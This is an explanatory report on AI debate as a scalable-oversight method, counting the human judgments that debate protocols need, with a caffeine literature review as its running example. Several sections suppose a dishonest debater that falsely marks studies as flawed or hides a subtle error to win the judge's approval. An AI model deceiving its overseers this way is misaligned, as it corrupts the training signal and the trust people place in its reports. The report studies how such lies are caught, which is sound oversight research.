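# How Many Human Judgments Do Efficient Debate Protocols Need?

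## What counts as a human-judgment query in a debate?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over whether an answer is right, and a judge decides who wins. The developer uses the verdicts as a training signal, rewarding the winner and penalising the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* and hypothesised that telling a lie is harder than refuting one. If they are right, a person who could not have worked out the answer can still reward the debater who tells the truth.

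In one of their examples, two debaters recommend a holiday destination, one Alaska and the other Bali. Alaska's advocate objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bali's advocate replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then has to decide only a question about passports, rather than compare the two destinations in full.

Debate would be of little use if judging it took as long as checking the work. A developer who trains a language model to draft contracts needs labels, which are verdicts on whether particular drafts are good. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so each trustworthy label seems to require an expert to read a whole draft. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) start from this case in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, as do Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) in *How to Avoid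 Debate*, which studies protocols where a single AI system has to convince the judge without an opponent.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that submits a large change to a codebase while a second system reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value. The argument narrows to one library call, then to the library's documentation, and finally to which version of the library runs in production. A person can check that last fact quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

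### Human judgment as an oracle

In the 2018 proposal, the judge is a person who reads the debate and picks a winner. For their proofs, Irving and colleagues replaced this person with an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. This let them compare debate with known classes of computational problems. But it also hid how much human judgment a debate needs, because a step that stands for a person's considered opinion counts the same as a step that adds two digits.

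In 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues separated the judge from human judgment. Their judge is a set of rules for deciding the debate, which a computer could apply. Human judgment enters through an oracle, a black box that takes a yes-or-no question and returns the answer in one step. Formally, the oracle is a function O: {0,1}^l → {0,1}, where a question is a string of l bits and an answer is one bit. They treat human judgment as a black box because nobody can write down how people decide whether a clause is fair or a study is sound. Well-known theorems in complexity theory show how a weak checker can verify a powerful machine's work, but they fail when part of the computation is inside a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to get around this by having two debaters compete.

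A human-judgment query is one question answered once by one person on the judge's behalf. If five raters assess the same clause, the judge has used five queries. The simplest version of the model assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. A stochastic oracle, which draws a fresh random answer each time, represents raters who disagree.

A question that takes a rater ten seconds, such as spotting a misplaced comma, and one that takes a day, such as reviewing a forty-page trial report, each count as one oracle query. The length of the question affects only the judge's running time, through l. A low query count therefore saves human time only if the individual questions stay manageable. The number of oracle queries is also only an upper bound on the number of questions that reach a person, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the oracle stand for any outside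 source that the computation consults, including search results, camera readings and replies from other software.

### A literature review as a running example

In the preprint of the same paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) describe a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to search the literature, exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks. The next steps are to pool the results with a standard statistical model and look for the sources of variation between studies. Most of this is routine for a machine, but deciding whether a study is methodologically flawed takes human judgment, and the plan requires that decision once for every candidate study.

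Suppose the search turns up 400 studies. A researcher who followed the plan by hand would need 400 answers about flaws from expert raters. In the debate, debater A carries out the plan and defends the claim that the plan, correctly executed, finds a benefit from caffeine. Debater B disputes this.

The transcript is A's record of the work. In the formal model it is a string of T entries, one for each step of the computation, and the last entry is the conclusion. For a language model it is the text the model produces while following the instructions. Each entry depends on a limited set of earlier ones. An arithmetic step depends on a handful of bits. An entry recording that study 217 is flawed depends only on the question put to the oracle, which is at most l bits long, including any text from the study. Someone checking that entry can ignore the other 399 studies.

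A fills in all 400 answers by predicting what a human would say, without consulting any raters while writing. A dishonest A can easily cheat by marking a few inconvenient trials as flawed until the pooled result comes out positive. B's task is to find one of these entries. The judge can then send the question about that study to a person, and in some protocols that single answer settles the debate.

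Such a protocol must be complete, meaning that true claims usually win, and sound, meaning that false claims usually lose. Completeness requires that if the plan, correctly executed, finds a benefit, an honest A persuades the judge with probability at least c, whatever B does. Soundness requires that if the plan finds no benefit and B is honest, the judge accepts A's claim with probability at most s, whatever A does. The definition requires 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0. When the oracle's answers are fixed, the protocols reach c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest side always wins. When the answers are random, there is only a gap between c and s. The developer can widen it by repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome, but each repetition needs a new set of human queries.

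The correct answer here is whatever the plan yields when the oracle answers every question about flaws. If raters share a blind spot about some kind of study, completeness and soundness still hold, but the protocol's conclusion reflects that blind spot.

The researcher can also leave the planning to A, asking only whether caffeine helps and requesting a plan, a justification of each step and the result. The claim in dispute then includes the soundness of the plan, which raises many more questions of judgment. In both versions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that A can write out its reasoning so that people with enough time could check every step.

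### Three numbers for a protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate protocol by the running time of the honest debaters, the running time of the judge, and the number of queries, Q, that the judge makes to the oracle. The rest of this report is about Q. The limit on debater time applies only to the honest strategies, and completeness and soundness must hold even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This reflects the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying.

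Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate doubly efficient when the honest debater runs in polynomial time and the judge's time grows linearly with the length of an oracle question and at most linearly with the length of the input. Q must also grow more slowly than the input, and ideally not at all.

One of their theorems covers any computation of T steps with fixed oracle answers. It allows cross-examination, in which the judge may read only part of the transcript and may question separate copies of a debater that cannot see one another's answers. The honest debater does O(T log T) work, the judge does O(l log T) work, where l is the length of one question, and humans give O(1) answers. Here O(·) hides constant factors and is unrelated to the oracle. For a review with a transcript of a million steps, log T is about 20, so the honest debater does about twenty times the work of carrying out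 the plan, and the judge's effort is about twenty times the length of one question, both up to a constant factor. The number of human answers stays the same whether the search finds 400 studies or 40,000, though it is not necessarily small. When the answers are noisy, that number is O(K²), where K bounds how far the probability of the final answer can move when the raters' probabilities move a little.

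### Four quantities that look alike

Papers on debate use "query" to mean several different things, and a protocol can need few queries in one sense but many in another. The caffeine review has a separate number for each sense.

Q consists of the questions the judge asks humans. In the review, this is one question about study 217, or several if the judge wants more than one rater's opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues insist that the answers come from actual people, because the goal is assurance that people would endorse the trained system's decisions.

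The debaters also query the oracle, but their queries take no human time. A answers all 400 questions about flaws from its own model of human judgment, acquired in pre-training or during the debates. In the theory, this is written as access to the same oracle O, which assumes that the debaters can predict human answers accurately, but not that they report their predictions honestly. When the researchers checked their theorem for noisy judges in Lean, a language for machine-verified proofs, they gave the participants separate oracles to count each one's queries. DeepMind's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* (2023) has a file on the query complexity of each player.

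Confusing the debaters' queries with the judge's can change the meaning of a theorem. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) study debates in which A splits a claim into subclaims over h rounds and a human checks one small claim at the end. They prove that any successful checker needs on the order of ρ^h oracle queries, where ρ bounds how strongly small errors in subclaims can change the claim they support. Their checker is B and the judge combined, so the lower bound applies to the total of B's predictions and the humans' answers. It does not rule out a protocol in which B makes nearly all the queries and a person answers once. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate needs only one query in this setting, but requires a debater to work through the entire tree of subclaims.

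The amount a judge must read can be measured separately. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debaters' messages, that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, log s + 3 bits are enough. Debater B names the gate where debater A went wrong, which takes log s bits, and the judge reads A's values for that gate and its two inputs. For a million gates, this is about 23 bits. The paper presents the measure as the amount of human oversight needed, which is accurate if a person does the reading. In the oracle model a program can do the reading, and the paper's proofs contain no oracle. The paper lists the effect of adding questions about human values as an open problem.

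Either measure can be high while the other is low. A judge might read a couple of dozen bits that point to study 217 and then ask a hundred raters about it. Another judge might ask one rater a single question with the full text of the study attached.

The last quantity is the total number of human labels in a training run, which is what a developer pays for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the number of human judgments needed for training equals the number of oracle queries the judge makes. That holds for each debate, but the total also depends on how many debates the developer runs. The total falls if a trained model stands in for the raters, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 for when there are too few human hours to judge every debate. Neither proposal has people judge debates once the system is in use. The debate theorems in the table below do not bound this total.

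| Work | Questions put to humans | Debaters' own work | What the judge reads or computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues (2018) | No separate count | No limit | Polynomial in the length of the question |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) | Constant for fixed answers, O(K²) for noisy ones | Total running time, with predictions of human answers included | Judge time, O(l log T) for fixed answers |
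| Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) | One, in the final round of each debate | B's effort, measured in calls to A | Polynomial judge time |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) | None in the model | No limit | At most log s + 3 bits; at least log n if the answer depends on all n input bits |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | One or more, depending on the protocol | Polynomial time for the single AI system | Judge time, bounded separately from queries |
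| Li and colleagues (2026) | One per debate, over many debates | A's time and oracle queries, counted separately | No separate bound |

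## How can one human judgment settle a very long computation?

One answer from one person can decide a dispute over a million steps of work if the debaters first narrow the dispute to a single step. Irving and colleagues described this method in 2018 but put no limit on how much work the debaters have to do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted it so that the honest debater's work is feasible. Their version requires debater A to be able to write out its whole argument in steps that people could check.

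### Perfect play in the 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues asked which questions a weak judge can settle with the help of a debate. They modeled the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and assumed that both debaters play perfectly. Alone, the judge can settle only questions in the class P. If one debater may present a piece of evidence, the judge can also settle questions in NP, whose answers may be hard to find but are easy to check, such as whether a very large sudoku has a solution. The opponent's reply and each further statement raise the judge one level in the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

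The proof relies on a textbook theorem that every PSPACE question is equivalent to a game in which two players take turns and a polynomial-time algorithm then computes the winner from their moves. If the answer is yes, the player arguing for yes can always win, and otherwise the opponent can. The debaters play this game, and the algorithm serves as the judge.

Counting primes, one of the paper's examples, shows how much computation perfect play can require. Suppose A claims an exact count of the primes below 2^100. A also states how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which splits the claim into two smaller ones. If the total is false, at least one of the smaller counts is false too, and B picks a false one. A then splits that half in the same way. After 100 rounds only one number is in dispute, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only adds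 and subtracts.

The debaters have a much harder job than the judge. To state the true total, A has to count the primes, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, which is about 10^15 steps for 100 bits and about 10^30 for 200 bits. To lie, A would only have to make up numbers that add up. B needs exact counts too, because without them it can't tell which half is false and has to guess 100 times in a row.

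Irving and colleagues offered the theorem as an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They wanted to show that a weak judge need not limit the system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues object that a theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power can justify a protocol in which an honest language model wins only by searching through every possible solution. No real model could do that search, so in training the honest side would lose to lies that are easy to produce.

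### Halving the disputed work

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict the claim to computations of T steps and require an honest debater to win with little more than T steps of work.

Their simpler protocol keeps the halving idea. It uses configurations, which are complete snapshots of a computation at one moment, including everything in its memory and the place it has reached. Halfway through the caffeine review, the configuration would hold the studies, the verdicts on flaws so far and any running totals. A begins by claiming that the plan leads from the starting configuration to the answer "yes" in T steps. The debate then runs as follows:

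1. A states the configuration at the midpoint of the disputed stretch.
2. B names the half that contains an error.
3. That half becomes the new disputed stretch, and the debaters return to step 1 until the stretch is one step long.
4. The judge checks that every configuration A stated is a valid one and that the last remaining step follows the plan.

The paper's pseudocode continues the debate in the half that B did not accuse. The proof requires the accused half, so this is evidently a mistake.

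If the plan leads to "yes", an honest A always wins. It carries out the plan once, keeps a record, and reports the true configuration at every midpoint. Whichever half B names, A's claim about that half is true, so the single step left at the end is correct and passes the judge's check. Extra computing power doesn't help B, because there is no false step to find.

If the plan does not lead to "yes", an honest B always wins. When A falsely claims that the plan leads from one configuration to another in a certain number of steps, at least one half of the claim is false whatever midpoint A states, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. This holds even if A chooses the midpoint in response to B's earlier choices. B finds a false half by running the plan from the start of the stretch to the midpoint and comparing the result with A's configuration. If they differ, B names the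 first half, and otherwise the second. The claim in dispute is therefore false in every round, and the last round leaves a false claim about a single step, which the judge rejects.

Suppose the transcript has T = 1,000,000 steps, and A falsely marks a study as flawed at step 612,000 but otherwise follows the plan. A's configuration for step 500,000 is right, so B names the second half. The configuration for step 750,000 is wrong because it contains the false verdict, so B names the stretch between 500,000 and 750,000. Each round halves the disputed stretch, and 2^20 is slightly more than a million, so 20 rounds reduce the dispute to one step. That step is A's verdict on the study, and the judge asks a person whether the study is flawed.

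The theorem gives Q as O(1), and the proof uses at most one human query. If B had caught an arithmetic mistake instead, the judge could have redone the sum without asking anyone. A plan may call on human judgment at every step, so in the extreme case one answer replaces a million.

The honest debaters each need only O(T log T) time. A carries out the plan once. B reruns at most the disputed stretch in each round, which takes T steps, then T/2, then T/4, and so on, for a total below 2T. Simulating a step takes up to O(log T) time because the debater has to keep track of a position in memory.

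The judge has to read about log T configurations of S bits each, which takes O(S log T) time. If a configuration of the review takes up 200,000 bits, the judge reads about 4 million bits to check a computation of a million steps. If it had all the human answers, it would spend less effort carrying out the plan itself. Halving always saves human answers, but it saves the judge's time only when the computation needs little memory for its length.

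Even so, the bound compares well with the best known result without an opposing debater. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that when a single AI system proves a result of this kind, the checker needs time proportional to S², up to logarithmic factors, under the best known method.

### Reading only the disputed step

Cross-examination reduces the judge's work much further by letting the judge skip most of what the debaters write. The technique comes from research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. The team was looking for ways for non-experts to get correct answers from experts.

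A dishonest debater can use a vague term, wait for the objection, and then choose whichever meaning escapes it. In cross-examination, the opponent can question a separate copy of the debater that has not seen the objection, so the copy has to settle on a meaning without knowing which one will be convenient. For debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

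With language models, a developer can run several copies or, more cheaply, query the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context. For an oracle with fixed answers, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues does not need the copies, only the judge's freedom to read selectively:

1. A writes out the whole transcript of the plan.
2. B names one entry that it claims is wrong, and the earlier entries on which it depends.
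3. The judge reads those entries and checks whether the disputed one follows from them, asking a person if it records a human judgment. If it does follow, A wins, and if it doesn't, B wins.

An honest A wins because every entry in a true transcript passes the check, whichever one B names.

Now suppose that carrying out the plan correctly gives the answer "no". A's transcript must still end in "yes", because A defends that claim. If every entry followed correctly from the entries before it, the whole transcript would match the true computation and end in "no". So at least one entry does not follow. An honest B finds such an entry by carrying out the plan and comparing its results with A's, and the judge rejects it.

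B can win by naming the first entry where A's transcript departs from the true one, which is usually not the final conclusion. Suppose A falsely marks study 217 as flawed and then computes a pooled average without it. The average misrepresents the evidence, but it follows correctly from the entries above it. If B names the average, the judge redoes the sum, finds that it matches, and awards the debate to A. B wins by naming the verdict on study 217 instead.

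The written proof does not cover one case, in which a dishonest B names a correct entry but lists the wrong earlier entries as its basis, so that the entry seems not to follow. A simple fix is to include in each entry a list of the earlier entries it depends on, which the judge can compare with B's list. If an entry's own list were wrong, B could name that as an error.

Each debater simulates the plan once, which gives the O(T log T) bound. The judge reads at most about l bits and needs about log T bits to locate each one, which gives O(l log T). The table compares the two protocols for a million-step review, ignoring constant factors and assuming a configuration of 200,000 bits and a question of 20,000 bits.

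| | Halving the transcript | Writing out the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| What A writes | About 20 configurations | 1,000,000 entries |
| What B does | Names a half, 20 times | Names one entry, once |
| Honest debater's time | O(T log T) | O(T log T) |
| Judge's time | O(S log T), about 4,000,000 | O(l log T), about 400,000 |
| Questions to people | At most one | At most one |

The judge's work grows very slowly with the length of the computation. If the plan grows from a million steps to a trillion, log T doubles from about 20 to about 40, so the judge's work only doubles. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which uses the cross-examination protocol for noisy judgments as a test case, describes the benefit as reliable oversight of computations that the judge could not feasibly perform.

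Writing the transcript in advance also commits A to one account of the computation, whereas under halving a dishonest A can adapt its midpoints as the debate goes on. This doesn't change who wins when the players are perfect, but it might when they are imperfect. In 2018 Irving and colleagues had two programs take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that acted as the judge. One program argued for the right digit and the other tried to make the judge choose a wrong one. With six pixels revealed, the honest program won 88.9% of games when its opponent had to name its false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the opponent could leave it open. This is weak evidence about debates over long transcripts, because the players were search programs with full access to the judge and the liar committed only to a single digit.

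### What one answer proves about the other steps

After the person answers the question about study 217, nobody has looked at the other 399 studies, so the judge relies on B for those. B gains by exposing any false entry, so if B names study 217 and the person sides with A, the judge concludes that there was no false entry for B to name. This inference is sound only if B would have found any false entry.

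Brown-Cohen and colleagues ensure this by assuming that both debaters predict human answers perfectly, and the protocols for fixed answers allow no mistakes. Suppose an honest A predicts each of the 400 verdicts correctly with probability 99%, and its errors are independent. The chance that all 400 are right is 0.99^400, or about 2%. In nearly every debate, A's transcript would contain at least one verdict that a human rater would reject, and B could win by naming it, even if the review's conclusion is correct. At 99.99% accuracy per question, the chance of a transcript with no errors rises to about 96%.

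Completeness has to hold against every possible B, not just a copy of A's model that might make the same mistakes and fail to notice them. An honest B with imperfect predictions has a similar problem, because some of A's correct verdicts look wrong to it and it can name only one entry. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can predict people, and they leave open whether debaters with approximately correct predictions would be enough.

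### When the AI system proposes its own plan

So far the researcher has supplied the plan for the review. When A has to come up with the plan, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat its proposal as a witness, the term in complexity theory for evidence that makes an answer easy to check. The witness for a sudoku is the completed grid, and the witness in the caffeine review is A's plan and justifications.

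The only addition to the protocol is an opening move in which A states its witness. The debaters then argue over a transcript that checks it. In the caffeine case, the transcript first records whether each justification in the plan is clearly correct, then records the plan being carried out. If the plan has 30 steps to justify and the search finds 400 studies, the transcript contains at least 430 human judgments. B still names one entry, and a person still answers at most one question, which might now be whether it is reasonable to exclude studies that lasted less than six weeks.

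The proof carries over from the protocol without a witness. If A has a valid witness, it writes a true transcript of the check, and no entry fails. If no valid witness exists, a correct check of any proposal gives "no", so a transcript ending in "yes" has a false entry for B to find. The theorem states that the honest debater's time is O(T), where T is the number of steps it takes to check the proposal, but its proof only reuses the earlier protocol, which takes O(T log T).

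T does not include the time needed to find the proposal, because the honest debater only has to run in polynomial time when it receives the witness as an input. A brute-force search, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to rule out for honest debaters, may still be necessary before the debate begins. If A wins against a capable B, the developer learns that a valid plan exists, but if A loses, the developer can't tell whether no valid plan exists or A failed to find one.

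*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post that explains the researchers' results in plainer terms, gives an example where the witness is a draft law. Robert Moses wrote laws for New York State that contained a few phrases giving him enormous power. The legislators who passed them didn't know how much power they were giving him. In a debate, A would defend the draft and B, with equal legal skill, would look for such a phrase. A person would then read only the passage B names.

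A phrase like that may look harmless until someone reads it beside a definition from 50 pages earlier. For B's objection to work, the transcript needs an entry that connects the two passages, and the question put to the person has to include both. The person still answers only one question, but it is longer and takes more time to answer.

### The argument has to exist in full

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a key requirement of their results, and a limitation, is that there must be a transcript people could check step by step. With debate, the human doesn't have to read the transcript, but in the protocol with cross-examination, A still has to write all of it.

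In the halving protocol, A still has to carry out every step of the computation to find the roughly 20 configurations it writes down. This is not a great obstacle in the caffeine review, because the plan already consists of steps that people understand. It is less clear what the transcript would be when a model answers from experience. A model that has read millions of pages might immediately judge that a trial looks unreliable without being able to explain why step by step.

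The post considers the objection that some computations can't be broken into steps that humans can judge. It answers this using the extended Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that a standard computer can run any physically possible computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment is itself a computation, so if the thesis holds, breaking the AI system's work into steps that humans can judge should make it at most polynomially longer.

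A transcript that is only polynomially longer than the AI system's computation can still be far too long. Suppose the version a person can judge needs the square of the number of steps that the system takes. A computation of a million steps then needs a transcript of a trillion entries. At 1,000 entries a second, a million would take about 17 minutes to write and a trillion would take more than 30 years, though the person would still answer at most one question at the end. The post gives a more realistic case in which the checkable argument is about as long as a language model's entire pre-training data, while the model has learned shortcuts that reach the answer quickly. In recursive debate, A tries to avoid writing such a long transcript by writing out only the parts that B disputes. The guarantees for the two protocols described here do not cover recursive debate, because B can then know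 that A's argument contains an error without being able to tell where it is.

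## How low can the count go, and is an opponent needed?

In the cross-examination protocol, a person answers at most one question, but the judge has to read B's pointer to the disputed entry to find out which question to ask. For a transcript of a million entries, the pointer is about 20 bits long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that a judge can avoid almost none of this reading.

Their measure, debate query complexity, counts the bits a judge must read to settle a yes-or-no question about n input bits. The debaters have unlimited computing power and may write messages of any length. The judge reads one bit at a time and can choose each one based on what it has already read. A protocol is valid if the honest debater can force the right verdict whatever the other debater writes.

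### Why the judge reads at least log n bits

The judge always reads the same position first. The bit there is 0 or 1, so the judge has at most two positions it can read second, at most four it can read third, and so on. Across all possible debates, a judge that reads ℓ bits can read at most 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^ℓ − 1 different positions.

Suppose the right answer depends on every input bit, meaning that for each bit there is some input where flipping that bit alone changes the answer. If the judge could never read that bit, flipping it would not change the verdict for any set of messages. The same debater could then force a win before and after the flip, even though the right answer had changed. A valid protocol must therefore let the judge reach any of the n input bits, which requires 2^ℓ − 1 ≥ n, so ℓ must be greater than log n. With a million input bits, the judge must read at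 least 20 bits.

In the caffeine review, suppose any one of the 400 verdicts about flaws could change the conclusion, and treat the verdicts as the input. The judge then needs at least nine bits, because eight bits can reach only 255 positions. Most of those nine bits direct the judge to the right study and carry no information about any study.

### Why log s + 3 bits are enough

The upper bound comes from checking a single gate in a circuit of s gates. A writes down the value of every gate. B then names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, or names the output gate if A's value for it is the answer B defends. If A's claim is false, at least one of these faults must exist, so an honest B can always name a gate. If the claim is true and A is honest, neither fault exists.

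The judge reads B's pointer and three of A's values. For a million gates, the pointer accounts for 20 of the 23 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol in which A writes no gate values. It adapts a game that Karchmer and Wigderson devised to study how much two parties must communicate. The debaters start at the output gate and walk down through the circuit. An AND gate outputs 0 if either input is 0, so the debater who says it outputs 0 points to an input that is 0. At an OR gate, the debater who says it outputs 1 points to an input that is 1. The walk ends at a single input bit. The judge reads that bit and one bit for each level of the circuit.

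For shallow circuits, the judge reads fewer bits with the walk than with cross-examination. A balanced tree of 1,023 gates has ten levels, so the judge reads 11 bits with the walk instead of 13. But if a million gates form a thousand levels, the judge reads 1,001 bits with the walk and 23 with cross-examination.

### What the logarithm pays for

The logarithm is consistent with the constant number of human answers in the earlier protocols because it comes only from finding the dispute, which a program can do. If one of the million gates records a rater's verdict, the judge follows B's 20-bit pointer to that gate and asks a person that one question.

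Choosing positions at random barely reduces the number of bits the judge must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge that makes random choices and may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log n − 3 bits. For a million input bits, the minimum falls from 20 without randomness to 17.

The proof takes two inputs that differ in one bit and have opposite answers, and builds a single set of messages that fits both. A writes what an honest A would write on one input, and B writes what an honest B would write on the other. Whichever input is real, one debater is playing honestly, so the judge should reach the right verdict. But a judge that doesn't read the differing bit sees the same thing in both cases, so it is wrong in one. With fewer than log n − 3 reads, a deterministic judge can reach fewer than an eighth of the input bits, so it errs on at least 7/16 of such inputs.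 A randomised judge is a mixture of deterministic judges, so it can't have a lower error rate on every one of these inputs.

They also show that a randomised judge who reads q bits can be replaced by one who makes no random choices and reads fewer than q + log N + 10 bits, where N is the combined length of the input and the messages.

The same construction, applied to human answers instead of input bits, shows that one human question is the minimum. Suppose the review's conclusion depends on study 217, which raters would call sound in one possible world and flawed in another, so A's claim is true in one and false in the other. In both worlds, A writes what it would write if the claim were true, and B writes what it would write if the claim were false, so the judge receives identical messages. If the judge asks nobody, it gives the same verdict in both worlds and is wrong in one.

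A judge could average less than one question per debate by accepting weaker guarantees. If it consulted a person in one debate out of five and tossed a coin in the others, it would be right 60% of the time, which satisfies the formal definition with c = 0.6 and s = 0.4. But raising that to 99% by majority vote would take about 130 debates and 26 human answers, whereas one answer would have been enough to settle the first debate.

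### Which problems need only logarithmic reading

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the computer advice, a hint of polynomial length that may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself.

The proof that logarithmic reading is enough for every problem in the class starts from the 2018 result that a polynomial-time judge can settle any PSPACE question by reading a whole debate. That judge's procedure can be written as a circuit of polynomial size. After the debate, A writes out the value of every gate in the circuit, and B names a gate whose value is wrong. A new judge checks that gate, so the debaters do nearly all of the judging as well as the arguing.

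The other direction starts from a judge that reads a·log n bits for some constant a, and so can visit fewer than n^a positions in total. The debaters can delete any round whose messages the judge never reads. Later messages may depend on a deleted round, but the honest debater can imagine an arbitrary reply from its opponent and continue from there. The remaining debate has polynomial length, and a polynomial-size table of everything the judge might do serves as the advice.

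The paper concludes that about 20 reads are enough for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem is. But 20 is the lower bound, and the theorem guarantees only a constant multiple of log n. If the original judge's circuit had n³ gates, the new judge would read about 63 bits. Delegating the judging again doesn't reduce this, because a judge that reads ℓ bits may need a circuit of about 2^ℓ gates, and checking that circuit takes ℓ + 3 bits.

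For hard PSPACE problems, the honest debaters may need exponential time. One of the paper's open problems is whether logarithmic reading is still possible when debaters have limited computing power. This problem doesn't apply to circuits that the debaters have enough computing power to evaluate, since each debater has to evaluate the circuit only once.

Nobody knows how to prove a much higher minimum for any specific problem in NP. Because log s + 3 bits are always enough, proving that such a problem needs log n + 6 bits would also show that any circuit for it has at least 8n gates. The best lower bound Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for a specific problem is about 5n gates, so proving that one with a million input bits needs even 26 reads would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

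### Why a lone AI system is harder to check

All of these protocols depend on B to catch A's errors. If A's false verdict on study 217 is too subtle for B to notice, the judge asks the one question about some other study and A wins. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally able AI systems with the right incentives, at least one of which tells the truth. They therefore looked for protocols in which a single AI system has to convince the judge.

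Two theorems make this look feasible. IP = PSPACE shows that a polynomial-time checker can verify any PSPACE computation by questioning a single untrusted system of unlimited computational power. The PCP theorem shows that, for problems whose solutions are easy to check, someone with a solution can encode it so that a checker gets useful evidence about whether it is correct from only three randomly chosen bits.

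But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023, both theorems are false when the computation can consult a black box. The theorems' proofs translate the computation into algebra, so that "x and y" becomes x·y and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The checker can then test the polynomials at random numbers other than 0 and 1. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a random test is likely to catch a lie about one step. This doesn't work for human judgments, because nobody has a formula for whether a study is flawed, and a rater can't give a verdict on a question that lies partway between two studies.

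Cryptographers face a related obstacle with computations that call an idealised random function. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner note in *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds* that real applications have to replace this function with a concrete one and look inside it, without a proof that the replacement is safe. A developer could similarly replace the raters with a model of them, but the judge would then be checking agreement with the model rather than with people.

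Chen and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-system method can work for every computation with an oracle. The difficulty arises when a computation's output depends on every answer. Suppose the researcher asks whether all 400 studies are sound, and A says yes although one is flawed. A judge that checks m studies at random finds the flawed one with probability m/400, so a 99% chance of finding it requires 396 human answers. In a debate, B would identify the study using nine bits, and a person would answer one question.

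### Computations that tolerate some wrong answers

Spot checks can be enough for a judge if the output doesn't depend on every single answer. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same, for every input, whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If the caffeine review is robust at ε = 1%, its conclusion stays the same when any four of its 400 verdicts are wrong, even those on the four most influential trials. When later questions depend on earlier answers, a changed answer can also change the questions that follow, but only the answers altered directly count toward ε.

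Their simplest protocol for robust computations uses cryptography:

1. A carries out the plan and records every question and answer. It sends the judge a short fingerprint of the record, computed with a hash function, which makes it infeasible for A to swap the record for another one later.
2. A proves to the judge, with a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, that it knows a record matching the fingerprint and that the plan leads to "yes" when run with the answers in that record.
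3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, and A reveals them along with evidence that they match the fingerprint.
4. A person answers each of the revealed questions, and the judge accepts only if every answer matches A's.

Kilian's method works here because the human answers are now data in a written record, and the rest of the plan is ordinary computation with no black box. The answers still need to be checked to see whether they are genuine. If the true conclusion is "no" but A's record leads to "yes", robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the answers are false. The chance that 2/ε random checks miss all of them is at most 1/e², or about 14%. The theorem states a looser bound, that a false claim gets through at most half the time.

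At ε = 1%, the judge needs 200 human answers. That is one answer for every two studies in a 400-study review, but the number stays at 200 even if the search finds 40,000 studies. At ε = 10%, the judge would need 20 answers.

An honest A can fail these checks by mistake. If A predicts raters' verdicts correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, the chance that all 200 spot checks agree is about 13%, even though a few errors could leave a robust conclusion unchanged. At 99.99% accuracy, A passes about 98% of the time. A judge that tolerated a few mismatches would reject an honest A less often, but it would need a larger sample to tell honest errors from fraud.

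The cryptographic protocol assumes that a dishonest A runs in polynomial time, because with unlimited computing power A could forge the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues give two other protocols that work even if A has unlimited computing power. Both rely on interactive proofs of proximity, which let a checker read a few entries of a long record and reject it if it is far from any record that would justify the conclusion. If the plan fixes all its questions in advance, the judge needs O(σ/ε) answers to keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 2^−σ.

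The count rises if the answers to some questions determine which questions come next. In the review, raters might first judge whether each trial is flawed, and then judge whether the exams in the sound trials are comparable. For a plan with d such levels, the judge needs about σd/ε answers, up to logarithmic factors. A also has to send a checksum of each level at the start. Otherwise, A could wait to see what the judge asked about the second level and then choose whichever slightly false version of the first level suited A.

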